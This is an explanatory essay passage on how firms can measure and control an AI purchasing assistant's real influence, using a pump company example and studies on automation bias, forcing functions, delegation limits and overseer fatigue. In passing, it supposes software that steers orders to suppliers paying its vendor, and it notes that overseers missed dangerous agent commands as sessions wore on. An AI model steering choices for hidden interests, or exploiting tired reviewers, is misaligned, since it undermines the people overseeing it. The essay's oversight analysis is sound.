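A rule that "the manager chooses" leaves open how far the software may influence her. An effect of 0.10 is plainly compatible with the rule and 0.92 is not, but people could reasonably disagree about 0.50. An average of 0.50 might come from a manager who gives the software some weight on every order, or from one who copies it on half of them and ignores it on the rest. The company can partly address this by deciding in advance what effect it would accept for each kind of order.

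The orders also have to stay comparable. If the bids get closer in quality, the effect may rise even if the manager is as careful as before. A company can use the same set of test orders each year, as long as the manager doesn't remember them. If it has no measurement from before the software became influential, it may learn who decides now but not whether that has changed.

Even a well-measured effect shows only where authority lies, not whether it should lie there. An effect of 0.92 may be good for the company if the software chooses foundries much better than the manager does, but the effect would be just as high if the software favoured foundries that paid its vendor a commission.

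## How to keep or recover a decision

Once the pump company knows that its software is choosing the suppliers, it can restore the purchasing manager's control, or it can give the software the right to decide and stop asking her to sign. Some measures change who has that right. Others change how hard she works on each order, or whether she will still know enough to judge an order in two years.

### Handing the decision over openly

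Removing a reviewer can save money even if the reviewer rarely rejects anything. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 public procurement officers in 26 districts. The experiment shifted authority from the monitors who approved purchases to the officers who made them, and also tested performance pay. Autonomy alone cut prices by 9% without lowering quality.

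The gain was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect except under monitors who approved promptly. Bandiera and colleagues also found that officers with more autonomy spent more time on procurement, but this lowered prices only where monitors had been causing delays. In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, the same researchers argue that requiring approval before purchase probably does more harm than good in many places. They recommend more autonomy followed by a rigorous audit, but warn that autonomy might attract dishonest officers.

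The pump company would save less this way, because a manager who signs within seconds causes almost no delay. Its case for transferring the decision therefore depends more on accuracy. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* presents the argument that a human reviewer only adds noise where an AI consistently outperforms people. Doctors often dismiss correct suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that agree with it. In the earlier fact-checking estimate, people deciding with GPT-5.6 Sol's help would also do worse than the model alone.

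Another advantage of open transfer over drift is that the company has to write down what the software may decide and name a person responsible for how it is set up. The manager then no longer takes the blame for orders she never judged, but the company no longer has her to catch errors. For decisions about people, such as loans, the law may also require a human reviewer.

### Registers, limits and end dates

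A decision register lists recurring decisions and records who may make each one and what part an intermediary may play. The stages of delegation that Trumpler and colleagues describe could be its headings. When software assesses a situation, a person should set the objectives and check its interpretations. When it plans and acts, a person should set its limits and supervise. When it coordinates other people or systems, a person should watch the overall objectives and step in if necessary.

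A register with the single entry "the manager chooses the supplier" would leave out the eight bids that someone else discards. If discarding bids had its own entry, the company would have to name who decides which ones to discard. But a written rule doesn't guarantee what people will do. Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits even though the law hadn't changed. The register is mainly useful as a record to compare with measurements of who really decides, and it goes out of date unless somebody maintains it.

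Limits restrict what the intermediary can do alone. A limit by value might let the software place any order under $5,000. This caps the loss on one order, but a faulty update that sent 200 such orders to a bad foundry could still commit the company to spending nearly $1 million, so it also needs a limit on the total. A value limit also misses actions that cost little but can't be undone, such as sending a foundry the drawings for a new pump. Any limit delays the cases above it, and staff may split large orders to stay below it.

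A delegation with an end date returns authority to the principal unless someone renews it, while an open-ended one leaves authority with the intermediary until someone acts. US surveillance law shows that end dates can work well or badly. In May 2011 Congress extended three expiring powers hours before the deadline, and President Obama, who was in France, had a machine sign the bill. When the powers came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress let them lapse briefly and restored them only after ending the bulk collection of phone records. By then the public had been arguing about the programme for two years, so the end date gave Congress an occasion to reconsider but was probably not why it ended the collection.

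When a company renews a delegation, the renewal is more likely to be a real decision if the person renewing it has new evidence, such as an audit of the past year's orders. If 50 delegations expire on the same day, the company's managers will probably renew them all with very little thought.

### A formula for adjusting authority

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes resetting an AI system's authority at every decision. The result is a weighted average:

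final figure = α × AI's figure + (1 − α) × reference figure

The reference figure comes from an independent process that the organisation has already validated. If the software recommends 80 days' stock of seals, the company's own formula gives a reference figure of 50, and α, the weight given to the software's recommendation, is 0.4, the company keeps 62 days' stock.

To choose α, the rule keeps a probability for each state the world might be in and updates it by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. It then calculates a quantity called Belief-at-Risk:

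Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H measures how uncertain the probabilities are, from 0 to 1; D measures how sharply they have just changed; and C is the expected loss. Suppose a shortage of castings would cost $10,000, and the company's estimate of the chance of one has held steady at 10%. With C in thousands of dollars, Belief-at-Risk is about 0.5. If the estimate jumps to 40%, Belief-at-Risk rises to about 5.1. The rule weighs the expected benefit of the AI's advice against a penalty of α times Belief-at-Risk, along with smaller considerations such as the cost of intervening. If only the AI's reported confidence rises, α stays the same.

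Dixon tested the rule on simulated investments and on historical market data with altered AI outputs. The table shows average yearly growth over 500 simulated runs in each condition.

| Simulated AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Dixon's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fails partway through | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improves over time | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Excellent throughout | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

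The rule protected investors well when the AI failed, but with an excellent AI it captured only a third of the possible gain. Dixon also compared it with five simpler rules, and it came first in three of four conditions. The scoring penalised delegating under risk, which the rule is built to avoid, so part of its lead was to be expected.

Dixon has not tried the rule in a working organisation, where it would face two difficulties. The probabilities that limit the AI's authority come partly from the AI's own evidence, although the rule also tracks how reliable the AI has been. The company also needs an independent reference figure, which it no longer has once the manager stops comparing bids. In addition, the formula suits amounts better than choices, because a company cannot average two foundries, though it could split an order between them.

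### Making the reviewer decide first

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the advice can't simply copy it. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and enforced pauses to interrupt quick judgements, and psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

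| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but hardly changed their overall score. People must therefore have lost nearly as much on the questions where the AI was right. They also found these designs more complex, and gave the lowest ratings to the ones that best protected them from wrong advice. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. The participants were online workers with little at stake, as in many of the experiments that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed.

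Trials with professionals have had similar results. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. They rarely changed their minds after seeing its answer, and they rated the AI less useful. They took no longer than the others, which counts against the usual objection that deciding first wastes time.

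In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 US doctors worked on diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but the doctors who started with the AI scored about nine points higher on final diagnoses and next steps.

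Unlike the radiologists, these doctors often revised their answers. Out of nearly 150 cases, their marks for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 and fell in 12. The AI had given each doctor a comparison of the two opinions, with comments on where they differed, which may have made its advice easier to use. But the doctors had pasted in their own answers, and the transcripts suggest that these influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. If the pump company wants two independent opinions, it should also hide the manager's choice from the software.

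At a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses, a committee of the loan officer and the branch manager decides each application, and passes difficult ones to a regional manager or sends the officer to collect more information. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes an experiment in eight branches, where committees saw a credit score for some applications, saw no score for others, and had to decide on a third group before seeing the score. Committees left over 40% fewer applications undecided when they had a score than when they had none. When they had to decide first, three-quarters of this improvement came before they saw the score, and they almost never changed their decisions afterwards.

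The committees seem to have worked harder because they knew a score was coming. Paravisini and Schoar suggest that members cared about being seen as good judges, though the trial could not confirm this. Loans the committees decided before seeing the score were no more likely to default than those they decided after seeing it. In this case, the automated score shifted authority from regional managers to the committees, who were closest to the decision.

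### Asking for reasons and asking less often

A company can also make its reviewer explain her reasoning, on the theory that she will notice a weak case when she tries to defend it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

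People prompted to look for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that prompt. But this group did not do reliably better than people who had no prompt. After adjustment for personal traits and the task, its odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half those of the unprompted group. Participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, although the people who got it accepted the most faulty drafts. These results don't yet justify using either prompt in a purchasing department.

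Many companies ask for reasons only when someone departs from a recommendation, which makes agreeing the easier choice, as it was for the people who had to supply corrections in the emissions experiment. Asking the manager to justify a random sample of her approvals as well would remove that bias, though she would have more to write.

Reducing the number of approvals leaves more time for each. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a way of doing social science with AI in which researchers approve a few important choices before they can see the results. This stops them from choosing whichever method gives the answer they hoped for. The paper reports fewer failures but does not measure how careful the researchers' reviews were.

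An AI can also hand back cases where its confidence is low. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians saw either all of an AI's predictions or only the accurate ones. In place of each withheld prediction, they saw a message that "the model defers to you". Withholding the wrong predictions reduced the harm they did but increased false negatives, perhaps because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A real system would do less well because it can't identify exactly which of its predictions are wrong.

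### How tighter control can backfire

A manager who often overrules an assistant gives the assistant less reason to gather information, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Software can't get discouraged, but the staff who collect its data might if the manager keeps ignoring its results.

Overruling a recommendation can also be a mistake. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan officers reviewed an accurate algorithm's recommendations. Officers who disagreed too often made worse decisions. The gains came from a small number of cases, especially those where the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. Showing officers those reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it made their corrections more accurate. A company that set its manager a target for overrides would increase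 their number without improving their accuracy.

Each added approval leaves the reviewer less attention for the others. Suppose the manager has an hour a day for approvals and needs 12 minutes to compare a set of bids, so she can handle five orders. After one bad purchase, the company also asks her to sign 15 small changes to existing orders. She now has three minutes per request, too little to compare bids properly. She could sign the small changes without reading them, but then her signatures would add nothing, and she would get used to approving without looking. Something similar may have happened to the testers of Anthropic's coding agent, who caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

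### Staying able to decide

The right to decide is of little use to someone who has forgotten how to decide. Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies for people who oversee AI agents, and recommend combining them because no single one is enough. They tested none of them, but research on other systems is relevant to most.

| Remedy | Example | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The overseer records a view before seeing the agent's | Less copying of wrong advice, but no consistent gain in accuracy |
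| Decision design | The agent finishes a batch of work, and the overseer reviews it as a whole | Cutting the number of prompts did not make people stricter in one experiment |
| Monitoring the overseer | Planted errors and records of review time | Airports have long experience with planted errors |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI | Only indirect evidence, from doctors who stopped using AI |
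| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation | Busy airport screeners missed more after ten minutes |
| Role design | The overseer gains nothing from approving | Accountability helped students but not pilots |

Breaks, rotation and planted errors work even when the overseer's judgement has already weakened. A drawback of monitoring, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, is that employers can use the data to judge their staff.

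Regular unaided work keeps a skill in use and shows whether it has faded. US aviation regulators have advised airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. The pump company could give its manager 20 orders a year with the ranking hidden. If the software chooses better than she does, some of those orders will go to worse suppliers. The company should therefore pick orders where a mistake would cost little, and reveal the software's choice before she signs.

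Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. It limits fatigue and spreads knowledge, so the company doesn't depend on one person. But moving the principal too often can strengthen the intermediary. The attendants in the mental hospital gained power partly because the physicians stayed only briefly. The pump company would do better to rotate its manager between orders handled with AI and orders handled without it than to replace her every year.

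A second supplier of advice makes it possible to leave the first. It can also discipline the first, as Glass Lewis apparently did with ISS. The pump company could run one order in 20 through a rival product. This would keep the rival usable and show what switching would change, but the company would have to pay for both systems.

### What the purchasing manager should keep

Evidence from lending helps a person work out which decisions to keep. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose loan officers see an AI's recommendation before deciding on small-business loans. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's advice when they collected and used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a form. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. In Lu's experiment, officers and the algorithm together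 did better than either alone, and rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

That is the strongest case for restoring human review, and it applies much more to some of the manager's orders than to others. She may have visited a new foundry and noticed that its best engineers were leaving, which no bid would mention. For a repeat order of standard seals, she probably has no information that the software lacks. In the earlier example, the software won most disagreements over routine castings but lost most over new foundries. Suppose 940 of the company's 1,000 yearly orders are routine.

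| Decision | Who decides | How the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat orders under $5,000 from approved foundries (940 a year) | The software, under a delegation that ends after 12 months | The manager re-examines 80 at random, with the ranking hidden |
| New foundries, parts with only one source, and anything hard to undo (60 a year) | The manager, who chooses before she sees the ranking | The company compares both choices with later deliveries |
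| Dropping bids that miss the published specification | The software | It returns a few dropped bids to the shortlist each month |
| Dropping bids for any other reason | The manager | She records the reason |
| What the score rewards | The manager proposes and the board approves | The board reviews it yearly and after every change by the vendor |

Spending an hour on each of the 60 orders and 15 minutes on each of the 80 would take her 80 hours a year. Comparing all 1,000 orders for five minutes each would take 83. Re-examining the 80 orders also gives her unaided practice.

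Three bad orders among the 80 could trigger a review. If the software's true error rate is 1%, chance alone would produce at least that many about one year in 20. If the rate has risen to 5%, above the 3.3% at which checking every order becomes worthwhile, the sample would contain at least three bad orders about three years in four, and she would find them provided she can recognise a bad order. Waiting a year would be too slow after a sudden failure, so a new version of the software, a jump in late deliveries, or one foundry winning far more orders than before should also trigger a review. The manager's own control should be reviewed too if, for example, it misses most of a set of planted errors.

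During a review, the 940 orders would return to her. That is about 18 a week, or an hour and a half at five minutes each, so she could manage it for a while. The board could then renew the delegation, narrow it or end it.

The division should be able to shift in either direction. If the software starts being right in most of the disagreements over new foundries, perhaps because it now has reports from site visits, the company should hand over many of those orders too. The manager would then mainly decide what the score should reward, a question that accuracy can't settle. If the company won't pay for her 80 hours, it would be better to hand over the 60 difficult orders openly and buy an outside audit than to keep having her sign orders she has no time to read.
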